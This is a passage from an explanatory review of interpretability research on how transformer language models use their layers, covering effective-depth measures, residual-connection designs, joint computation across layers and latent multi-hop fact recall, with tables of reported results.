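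By this measure, models with at least 7 billion weights scored between 1.15 and 2.30, although they have 32 to 64 layers. Qwen3.5-27B, with 64 layers, scored 1.34. Hu and colleagues' measures gave values between 46 and 59 for a Qwen 2.5 model with the same number of layers. These numbers are too far apart to be estimates of the same quantity, although both are called "effective depth".

The clearest reason not to read the low scores as waste is that untrained models score almost the same, so the scores can't measure how much of its depth a model has learned to use. Gahtan and colleagues also measured networks with random weights. After dividing each score by the number of layers, they found that trained and random versions differed by at most 0.018. For OLMo-2-7B, the two values were 0.037 and 0.036.

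The correlation between writes still needs an explanation. Gahtan and colleagues found that a model's real scores were lower than expected from the sizes of its writes alone, but higher than expected when they included the correlations as well. Writes would be correlated if many layers did similar work, so the result is compatible with averaging. It need not conflict with the nearly unrelated directions that Liu and colleagues found, because Gahtan and colleagues' measure ignores rotations. Two layers can write in perpendicular directions and still count as similar if they group texts in the same way.

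### Changing the connections between layers

Most of these results come from models with the standard residual design. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether other designs use depth differently. They trained ten kinds of transformer with about 400 million weights each, varying the number of layers from 16 to 32 and, for three of the designs, up to 70. They made deeper models narrower to keep the total size constant, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

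The standard design got slightly worse as it became deeper and narrower, but two other designs improved. Hyper-connections replace the single running sum with several, which the model learns to mix. Full attention residuals let each layer form its own weighted combination of all earlier layers' outputs.

| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Strongly dependent pairs | Order-sensitive pairs |
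| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% | about 46% |

The last two columns describe pairs of layers in the later three-quarters of the 32-layer models. A pair counts as strongly dependent if skipping the first layer changes the second layer's write by more than 45 percent of its length, and as order-sensitive if swapping the two layers changes the loss by more than 15 percent.

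The differences in loss are small: perplexity is about 2 percent higher for the standard design and 3 percent lower for the other two. The differences between layers are much larger. In the standard design, most later layers can be swapped with little damage, as averaging predicts. In the other two, order matters for more than a third of the pairs, which suggests more sequential work. This does not prove composition, because successive coarse and fine corrections can also depend on order.

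The two successful designs behaved differently in some tests. With full attention residuals, logit-lens readings approached the final prediction unevenly, and removing layers in many parts of the model did damage. With hyper-connections, the readings approached it smoothly and removing a single layer usually still did little harm, so a model can evidently depend more on the order of its layers and yet tolerate losing one.

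Simplified versions of attention residuals and hyper-connections stopped benefiting from extra depth. At 1.6 billion weights, full attention residuals still did better in deeper models, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear gain. Wang and colleagues attribute this to hyper-connections needing more careful tuning.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested much deeper stacks, up to 512 layers. The standard design stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512, while a design with a wider residual stream kept improving over almost the whole range. According to Wang and colleagues, recent large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use redesigned residual connections. Conclusions drawn from Llama 3.1 may therefore not apply to these models.

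### Protein models

Protein language models can be used to test whether these findings hold outside human language. They use the same transformer architecture but learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the layer-skipping and lens tests on 26 of these models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, some fill in hidden ones, and some generate sequences by diffusion, gradually filling in a masked sequence.

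In most model families, skipping an early or middle layer had a large effect on later computation, while skipping a late one had little. The pattern was usually clearer in larger models. Siji and colleagues also used the output of each layer to predict the mutation effects recorded in 217 sets of laboratory measurements. In the larger ESM2 models, accuracy levelled off well before the last layer.

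Protein models assign probability to only about 20 amino acids, yet their late layers still mostly adjust the confidence of a prediction that is already in place. This makes it less likely that late refinement in language models comes from the need to spread probability over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. All the models are transformers, so their shared architecture remains a possible cause.

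By contrast, ESM3, which takes both protein sequences and three-dimensional structures as input, hardly improved in accuracy on mutations until after the first 60 percent of its layers. In those first layers, its states for a protein's sequence closely resembled its states for the structure, but the resemblance then fell sharply. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form before the later layers do the main processing. If so, ESM3 has at least two stages, and the second depends on the first.

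## Measuring what layers compute only in combination

Experiments that skip one layer, or compare layers in pairs, can miss a computation that needs three or more layers. For example, a later layer might add something new only when two earlier layers have both contributed. Kim and Lim built a measure of this joint computation and used it to follow seven language models through training.

### From two layers to three

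With F(1,2) for the state after both layers have run, F(1) and F(2) for the states after only one, and F(none) for the state that entered the pair, the calculation that Yan and colleagues used for two blocks gives

d = F(1,2) − F(1) − F(2) + F(none)

For three layers, the calculation starts from the result with all three, subtracts the result for each pair, adds back the results for single layers and subtracts the untouched input:

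U = F(1,2,3) − F(1,2) − F(1,3) − F(2,3) + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) − F(none)

What remains is the part that no single layer or pair explains. Suppose the state starts at 1, layers 1 and 2 each add 1 whatever they read, and layer 3 writes only the excess over 2.5. With all three layers, the state ends at 3.5. Layers 1 and 2 together bring it to 3. Either of them followed by layer 3 brings it to 2, because layer 3 then has nothing to write. The single-layer results are 2, 2 and 1, so

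U = 3.5 − 3 − 2 − 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 0.5

Every pair in this example has a d of 0, so testing only pairs would wrongly suggest that the layers are independent. If layer 3 instead wrote half of what it read, each earlier layer would raise what layer 3 writes by 0.5, and both together would raise it by 1. Their effects would add, so the three-layer component would be 0.

For a group T of k layers, the general formula is

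U(T) = Σ (−1)^(k − |S|) · F(S)

where the sum runs over every subset S of the group, and |S| is the number of layers in S. A group of six layers requires 64 subsets, and each additional layer doubles the work.

Layers with large writes would tend to have large joint components too, so Kim and Lim divide by the length of the last layer's write, w:

value = ‖U(T)‖ / ‖w‖

Here w is what the last layer writes when all the earlier layers in the group have run. A value near 0 means the last layer's write does not depend on the earlier layers' joint result. The write may be the same whatever the earlier layers do, or each of them may affect it separately. A value near 1 means the joint component is about as large as the last layer's whole write. The example with the excess over 2.5 gives exactly 1.

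The value is not a percentage, because the joint component can be larger than the write. Suppose layers 1 and 2 again add 1 each, while layer 3 tops the state up to 2.5 but always writes at least 0.25. Layer 3 writes 1.5 if neither earlier layer has run, 0.5 if one has, and 0.25 if both have. The joint component is 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 0.75, which is three times the write when both have run. Layer 3 is only making up a shortfall here, so a high value can come from refinement as well as composition.

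### Growth during training

Kim and Lim studied OLMo-1B, Amber-7B and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. All seven have publicly released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They measured every run of two to six adjacent layers, using text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For Pythia, they compared the random starting weights with the checkpoint at step 64,000, a little under halfway through training. For OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, the baseline was the earliest released checkpoint.

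| Layers in group | Pythia-6.9B, baseline | Pythia-6.9B, later | Amber-7B, baseline | Amber-7B, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The value rose in all 35 combinations of model and group size. The smallest increase was 1.6-fold, for pairs in Pythia-1B, and the largest was 64-fold, for groups of six in Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-1.4B, the values stayed near their starting level for the first 2.1 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the training that Kim and Lim covered.

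The growth is more informative than the values. Even with random weights, pairs in Pythia-6.9B scored 0.30, because any layer that responds to its input will respond to a change in it. The value of 1.40 for groups of six also doesn't mean that they matter more than pairs, because the formula for six layers combines 32 versions of the last layer's write, one for each subset of the five earlier layers, while the formula for a pair combines two. If those versions were unrelated vectors of equal length, the value would be about 5.7 for six layers and 1.4 for two. Kim and Lim also advise against comparing growth across group sizes.

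Other signs of coordination appear during training. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng et al., 2024) compared how layers respond to small changes in their input. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, these responses became more aligned as training went on. But layers that respond alike may be doing similar work, as averaging and refinement both predict.

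*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measured synergy, the information that two attention heads carry only together. In Pythia-1B, a peak in synergy emerged in the middle layers during training. In other models, adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered maths scores more than adding it to random heads. The measure tracks only how active each head is over a 100-token response, so it cannot show that one head uses another's result.

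Some of the growth could come from layers learning to correct each other. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in OLMo 7B did not consistently correct each other when training was 5 percent complete. Consistent correction had begun to appear by 21 percent and strengthened from there.

### Deleting the joint component

To test whether the joint component affects predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the residual stream just after the group's last layer, then let the rest of the model run as usual. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. The table shows the factor by which perplexity rose.

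| Layers in group | Pythia-6.9B, joint component | Pythia-6.9B, random | Amber-7B, joint component | Amber-7B, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 809 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 63 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1,472 | 162 | 2.7 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 1,253 | 898 | 1.8 | 1.20 |

Deleting the joint component did more damage than the control in all 35 combinations, though sometimes only slightly. For groups of five in Pythia-410M, it did 6.4 and 5.9 times as much damage.

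Deleting the three-layer component multiplied Pythia-6.9B's perplexity by 809, from 19.3 to about 15,600, and Amber-7B's by only 1.8. Relative to the random change, however, the deletion had a similar effect in both models. It raised the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, about 10 times as much as the random change did in Pythia-6.9B and about 12 times as much in Amber-7B, although both changes affected Amber-7B far less.

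For a pair of layers, subtracting the joint component leaves h + g1(h) + g2(h), which is the output of running the two layers in parallel. Calvo González and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B and found that doing it to 13 pairs at once raised perplexity by a factor of only 1.5. Leaving the first few layers unchanged probably helped. Pythia-6.9B was also the more fragile model when Sun, Pickett and colleagues rearranged layers. The damage evidently depends a good deal on the model and on which layers are changed.

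The random control is weak because a state in Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 numbers, so a random direction barely overlaps with any particular direction the model uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that pushing states in purely random directions changed the predictions less than equally large pushes in directions that matched the spread of real states. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that, in newer models, pushes in some directions could change the output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as pushes in others.

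A tenfold difference in loss could therefore arise because the joint component lies along directions the model uses and the random vector does not. A stricter control would remove a part of what the last layer writes that has the same length but does not depend on the whole group. The deletion test shows that the model uses the joint component, but not that the component matters because it is joint.

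### Unusual states and distant layers

Like other lesions, Kim and Lim's partial runs give layers unfamiliar inputs, and the formula would count a layer's erratic response to those inputs as joint work. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push internal states outside their natural range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that are normally dormant. They did not test layer skipping, which carries the same risk.

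*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes gentler interventions than skipping a layer, such as substituting a state from another input or choosing the replacement that distorts the model least. Kim and Lim skip layers because no other intervention makes the joint component exactly zero whenever a layer in the group is missing.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, applying the same inclusion and exclusion to the loss instead of the state in four Qwen3, Gemma and Llama models. They divided each model into groups of one or two layers and tested about 53,000 combinations of removed groups. Apart from a few critical groups, usually the first ones, removing two nearby groups together raised the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. This excess remained when they replaced the removed groups with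 their average writes, so missing writes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, an average write ignores the text, so these states were still not fully normal.

The extra loss shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond about 10 layers. This makes Kim and Lim's restriction to adjacent layers less worrying, but a rare dependence between distant layers might hardly affect the average loss. Csordás and colleagues found some distant pairs that were strongly dependent.

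### Composition or redundancy?

The sign of the extra damage also helps distinguish composition from redundancy. If one layer builds on another's result, removing either layer loses the result, and removing both loses little more. Each single removal might do 1 point of damage and the double removal also 1, which is less than the sum. If the layers are redundant, removing either one might do no damage and removing both might do 1 point, which is more than the sum. Outside the critical groups, Su and colleagues found that the joint damage exceeded the sum, which fits redundancy better than composition. In two of their four models, the extra damage was also greater for groups with more similar writes, even after they accounted for distance.

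The critical groups showed the opposite sign, but this is weak evidence of composition because removing any one of them already more than doubles perplexity. Once a model has failed, further removals cannot add much to the loss.

Kim and Lim contrast layers working jointly with a stack of "nearly independent refinements". Their results are strong evidence against full independence, but refinement doesn't require independence. The joint component is also a list of thousands of numbers with no readable meaning, and the measurement doesn't identify any intermediate result in it.

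Kim and Lim do not determine why dependence grows. Greater dependence may allow a model to compute more complex functions, or it may develop because the model has learned tasks that need several steps. They suggest varying how many sequential steps a task needs, or tracking whether dependence appears before or after a particular ability.

### Similar states, weaker dependence

Kim and Lim also compared dependence with the similarity measure that Gahtan and colleagues used, centred kernel alignment (CKA). In all seven models, pairs of layers with more similar states depended less on each other, with correlations from −0.66 to −0.19. Some of this correlation is expected, because a small write leaves the state almost unchanged and gives the next layer little to respond to.

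In Pythia, the similarity and dependence measures often led to similar choices about which layers to remove. In Amber-7B, similarity was misleading. Removing the adjacent pair of layers with the most similar states raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the pair with the least similar states raised it only to 26.9. Removing the least dependent pair raised it to 23.8.

Low dependence doesn't guarantee that removing layers will do little damage either, because a layer can do essential work without relying on its neighbours. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 were the least dependent pair, yet removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233. Removing the most dependent pair raised it only to 91.

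### Why dependent layers can be cheap to skip

Dependence between layers is strongest in the early-to-middle layers of the Pythia models, particularly for larger groups, and many of the layers that can be skipped with little damage come later. In Pythia-6.9B, removing layers 3 to 6, the most dependent group of four, raised perplexity from 19.3 to about 8,100, while removing layers 22 to 25, the least dependent group, raised it to 40. Amber is an exception, because its most dependent layers are near the end and removing them does little more damage than removing the least dependent ones.

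The measure is also relative to what the last layer writes, which may be small compared with the state, so even a value of 1 can mean that the state changes only slightly. The Hydra effect is another case where layers depend strongly on each other but removing one does little damage.

Much of what a run of layers contributes to predicting ordinary text may also be simple. Su and colleagues replaced eight consecutive layers of the 40-layer Qwen3-14B with a linear map, and perplexity rose only from 15.0 to 19.1. A linear map cannot reproduce a rule such as "write only the excess over 2.5", so these layers apparently do little joint computation of that kind for the average word.

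Results differed on knowledge questions. Su and colleagues removed 10 layers from the same model, choosing those that mattered least for Wikipedia text, and again added linear repairs. Perplexity rose to 21.9, and the model's score on MMLU, the four-choice exam, fell from 80.8 to 24.7 percent, no better than guessing. When they instead chose the 10 layers using a separate set of MMLU questions, the model scored 75.1 percent.

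## Questions that require combining remembered facts

Some questions seem to require a model to build one result on another, though predicting an average word may seldom require this. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song before it can recall that he married Yoko Ono. Each recalled fact is a hop, and Lennon, who is not named in the question, is the bridge entity. A model can write Lennon's name before answering and read it back for the second hop, but if it has to answer immediately, it must make both hops inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning.

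### Shortcuts to the right answer

A model could answer correctly without making two hops. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" appear together in many documents, so a model could learn to associate them directly. It could also guess, since "the United States" is often right when a question asks for a country. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes the early evidence as inconclusive. In a 2024 study by Sohee Yang and colleagues, for example, performance varied widely across question types.

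Later that year Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove the shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They also discarded a question if the model still answered it correctly with the subject's name, or the whole description of the bridge entity, removed. Without these precautions, models seemed to combine facts about three times as often.

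Their measure, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions a model gets right among those where it can answer both single-hop questions. These are the scores of the two best models, in percent:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All types | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Country | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Year | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 go through a year, such as the year of someone's birth, and only 166 go through a country. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, its overall score rose to 92.8 percent, so it had the facts and could combine them in text.

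Nobody outside the companies can check what these two models were trained on. OLMo 7B's training data is public, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that a question's subject and answer never appeared in the same training sequence. The model learned both single facts for 110 two-hop questions and answered 13 of those questions correctly at some point. For 12 of the 13, it learned the single facts before it could combine them. Even a fairly small model can therefore combine facts occasionally.

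### Teaching a model new facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden training data by inventing facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of such facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

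All four models learned the facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on the 243 held-out pairs. But Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt.

Llama could also combine facts when only one of them was new. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that the invented Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Llama answered about 20 percent of these questions correctly. It correctly answered only about 65 percent of the single-hop questions about the real-world facts, so it combined the facts in roughly 30 percent of the cases where it had learned both.

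Balesni and colleagues call this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, because no document could have linked the invented person to the answer. The experiment rules out memorised answers, but the model may not have taken two steps when it answered, since fine-tuning can itself create a direct link between the person and the answer.

### Longer chains and newer models

Small models trained from scratch develop late the ability to combine remembered facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth-year questions in which the bridge entity was an unnamed person. Every model answered the one-hop version almost perfectly. On the two-hop version, only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent, and most other models scored near chance. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of the larger models'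 advantage.

The largest commercial models do better. One set of questions from January 2026 includes "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that always gave the most common answer would score less than 5 percent. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of the three-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 and 34 percent. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

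Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so the test used prompts that discouraged it and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning could still have been hidden, but then the model would probably have done better on the four-hop questions than it did.

Gemini 3 Pro's score falls more at four hops than accumulated errors would explain. If each additional hop succeeded 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, the model would score 36 percent on three hops and 22 percent on four. Its actual three-hop score fits this prediction, but its four-hop score is much lower than predicted. The model may have run out of layers for another hop, although the four-hop questions may also have involved harder facts.

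Following a chain of facts is easier when the facts are in the prompt. When the prompt included tables of all the necessary facts and repeated both the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-hop question and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in recalling each fact from the weights in time for the next hop.

GPT-6 Astra can combine longer chains of facts. In a small test of 24 newly written prompts, one question requires the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it, and each description adds a hop.

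| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each score comes from 20 or 50 attempts, so the difference between 70 and 62 percent could be due to chance. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. The longest version has six hops if the model makes each one separately, but it may not need to, because Ulm and the Danube appear together so often that a model could treat the two names almost as one.

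### Why filler words help

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with a count from 1 to 300. The numbers have nothing to do with the question, yet they raised the scores of the most capable models considerably:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

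Adding filler to a prompt doesn't lengthen the longest chain of computation from the question to the answer. Each layer can use only the outputs of earlier layers, so in a 60-layer model that chain has 60 layers, whether the prompt contains 20 tokens or 320. Written reasoning can lengthen the chain, because the model feeds each word it writes back into the first layer and can start a new chain from it. Filler can't carry a result back to the first layer, because it is the same whatever the model computes.

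The extra tokens do give the model room to work in parallel. Suppose the model finds Tesla's age at layer 40, but only layers 20 to 30 can look up elements. With few tokens, the model finds the age too late to use those layers. With 300 extra tokens, some positions could look up elements 80, 81, 82 and so on in advance, while another works out the age. A later layer would then only have to select the entry for 86. Extra positions could also repeat the same recall several times and average out the errors. The scores don't show which of these happens. In principle, parallel work can complete a chain of k hops in about log k rounds, as a later section explains.

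Repeating the question helps about as much as filler, and it also lets the model process every word of the second copy with access to the whole question. In the first copy, the model processes "What element" without access to "Tesla", because it can use only earlier tokens as context.

### Chains compared with sums

If models are better at parallel than at sequential work, adding several facts should be easier for them than chaining them. For example, a model asked to add the atomic number of uranium (92) to Euler's age at death (76) can look up both numbers at the same time because neither depends on the other.

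On questions that required adding two remembered numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89 percent with filler, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86 percent with the question repeated. A harder version asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum. This added only one lookup, but Gemini's score fell to 36 percent and Claude's to 7 percent. Missing knowledge can't explain Claude's drop, since it answered 99.7 percent of the single-hop questions in the related test correctly. The two versions used slightly different facts, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

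Models were also better at adding N facts than at following N hops. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six facts, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75 percent of the time, although the typical total was 288.

### Do the hops happen in order?

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two hops inside six models. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal state into a separate prompt containing short descriptions of well-known names. If the model then describes John Lennon, the copied state presumably represented him.

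In the Imagine question, they looked for Lennon at the word "Imagine", where his description ends, and for Yoko Ono at the last word, "is". The table shows the average layer at which each first became readable in questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | Total layers | Bridge entity, end of its description | Answer, last word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
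| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The bridge entity comes before the answer in every model, as composition predicts. But the method found the bridge entity in only 46 to 75 percent of the correctly answered questions, and nearly as often in questions the models got wrong. At the last word, the answer became readable before the bridge entity, on average, in three of the six models. That needn't contradict composition, because a model could use the bridge entity without making it readable at the last word.

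Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found a sharper conflict in longer chains. They used the same method on Llama 3 8B and an older model, GPT-J, with questions of up to four hops from MQuAKE. These are the average layers at which the first bridge entity and the final answer became readable:

| Model and hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last word |
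| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, two | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J, three | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J, four | 5.4 | 9.5 |

In four-hop questions, Llama's answer appears before the first intermediate result. If both measurements are accurate, the model cannot have derived that early answer from that result. Liu and colleagues propose that models recall many related facts at once in the early layers, and that later attention layers extract the answer. On this view, step-by-step and direct routes both contribute to the answer. If the step-by-step route added 0.54 to the answer's probability and a direct route added 0.20, the total would be 0.74, about a quarter of it from the direct route.

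The averages make the inversion look more secure than it is. Patchscopes often produces random text from early layers, and that text may include common names such as countries and cities. The procedure also gives each layer 96 chances to produce the answer, because it copies one state into 32 layers of the second prompt and generates text three times for each. If each output had a 1 percent chance of mentioning the right country by accident, the layer would seem to contain it 62 percent of the time. An answer that is a common name could therefore be detected in a layer before the model has computed it.

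Liu and colleagues tried to remove this noise by keeping only the outputs most relevant to the question. Llama's answer still came first in the four-hop questions, but under one filter its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. The pattern is also less clear in individual questions than in the averages. The answer preceded the first bridge entity in 37 percent of the two-hop questions where both were readable, and in 70 percent of the four-hop ones. If the two timings were unrelated noise, the answer would come first in about half. The four-hop figure is clearly higher, but it comes from only 116 questions.

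A readable answer may also have no effect on the output. Liu and colleagues corrupted early states at the last few words, which did large damage in GPT-J. In Llama 3, it did much less damage than corrupting the subject. The early answer therefore seems to matter little in Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion. These early states do matter in GPT-J, but its averages show no inversion. The results make it doubtful that models work through long chains strictly hop by hop, but they don't establish that models usually reach the answer without the intermediate results.

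### A direct link from subject to answer

A network can correctly answer two-hop questions, which require combining two remembered facts, without retrieving one fact and then using it to find the other. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) studied a one-layer model in which each input word gives every possible output a score, and the model picks the output with the highest total. This model has no later step that could use an earlier result.

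Suppose Ann's spouse is Bea, and Bea was born in Rome. The scores might be:

| Input word | Bea | Rome | Oslo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| spouse | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| birth city | 0 | 6 | 6 |

"Ann" and "spouse" give Bea 5 points and Rome 1, so the model answers Bea. "Bea" and "birth city" give Rome 7 and Oslo 6, so it answers Rome. "Ann", "spouse" and "birth city" together give Bea 5, Rome 7 and Oslo 6, so the model correctly answers Rome without identifying Bea as Ann's spouse.

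The single point that "Ann" adds to the score for "Rome" decides the answer, even though no training example links Ann to Rome. The point comes from what Lin and colleagues call an identity bridge, an extra training task in which the model repeats "Bea" when given "Bea". With this task, "Ann" and "Bea" must both raise the score for the output "Bea". Training tends to find solutions in which such words share a pattern of scores, so "Ann" also raises the score for "Rome", as "Bea" does. Lin and colleagues prove, for a simple version of the two-hop task with many entities, that the model answers correctly when trained with the identity task and fails without it.

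The shortcut became less accurate when subjects had up to nine first-hop relations instead of one, because a direct link from Ann to an answer cannot easily distinguish her spouse's birth city from her teacher's. Full GPT-2 models declined in much the same way, which suggests that they relied on a similar link. With stronger regularisation, which discourages large weights, GPT-2 did better, and its internal state after "Ann" and "spouse" came to resemble its state for "Bea", as expected if the model were making the first hop.

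Lin and colleagues found signs of direct links in larger language models too. They fine-tuned models on single facts, then gave them prompts with the first relation missing, such as "the novel was born in the city of" instead of "the novel's author was born in the city of". After fine-tuning, the models gave the author's birth city a higher probability. The increase was small for questions they still got wrong. This is only a correlation, but direct links could also explain the result with Nadia and Scala. Learning that Nadia's favourite language is Scala could have linked her directly to the language's creator.

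Biran and colleagues discarded questions that a model could answer with the first relation missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". This removes the strongest direct links, but a weaker link that raises the answer's score without ranking it first would pass the filter and could still help with the full question. Yang and colleagues did not run this test. They excluded questions whose subject and answer appear in the same document, but in Lin and colleagues' model a direct link formed even though no training example contained both.

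### Swapping the bridge entity

If a model uses the bridge entity, replacing that entity should change the answer accordingly. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested this in Gemma-2-27B with puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the answer is Ottawa. The model has to infer from the examples that it should find the city's country and then that country's capital.

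The experiment used pairs of puzzles about different countries. The answer to the first was a capital, and the answer to the second was a telephone code. The output of two attention heads in layer 24 was copied from the second puzzle into the first. This moved the model towards the capital of the second country, whereas it should have moved towards a telephone code if the heads carried the finished answer. In one set of these tests, the second country's capital became the top answer more than 40 percent of the time and entered the top ten at least 73 percent of the time. Before the copying, it had typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

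This is much better evidence of composition than finding the country with a lens or a probe. The heads that distinguish capitals from telephone codes were mostly in deeper layers, which fits the order of the two steps. But in more than half the cases, the replacement capital did not become the top answer, so other routes probably contribute. The swap had a strong effect with 20 examples but did little with two. A smaller Gemma model showed a weaker version of the same mechanism.

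### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail when they compute the bridge entity too late, because the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. They tested this with back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position, so that the state passes through some of the layers again. With the best choice of layers for each question, back-patching corrected up to 66 percent of the answers that models had got wrong.

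The figure can be reached only with hindsight, because choosing the best layers requires knowing the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair independently had a 0.2 percent chance of producing the right answer by accident, trying them all would succeed 63 percent of the time. The timing evidence also supports the explanation only modestly. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later for questions the model got wrong than for those it got right, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

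In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the failure in small transformers trained from scratch. They used a set-up from earlier work on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and learns to generalise only after much longer training. Their eight-layer model learned 40,000 invented facts and was also trained on two-hop questions that used only 95 percent of those facts.

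After long training, the model answered new two-hop questions about the practised facts perfectly. It later improved on questions whose first fact came from the other 5 percent. When the second fact came from that 5 percent, its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it could recall that fact when asked for it alone.

In this model, the hops seem to happen in order. The logit lens showed the bridge entity by layer 5, and the answer became more likely in later layers. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the layer 5 state with one for the same bridge entity from a different fact. As training went on, the model gave the right answer after this swap more often, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at about the same time.

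The failures come from what the upper layers learn. When the model only has to recall that Lennon's spouse is Ono, its lower layers find Ono and its upper layers just turn that result into an output. A linear map could reproduce this step almost exactly. In the Imagine question, the lower layers have to find Lennon first, so the upper layers must look up his spouse. They learn to look up only the facts that appear as the second hop in practice questions.

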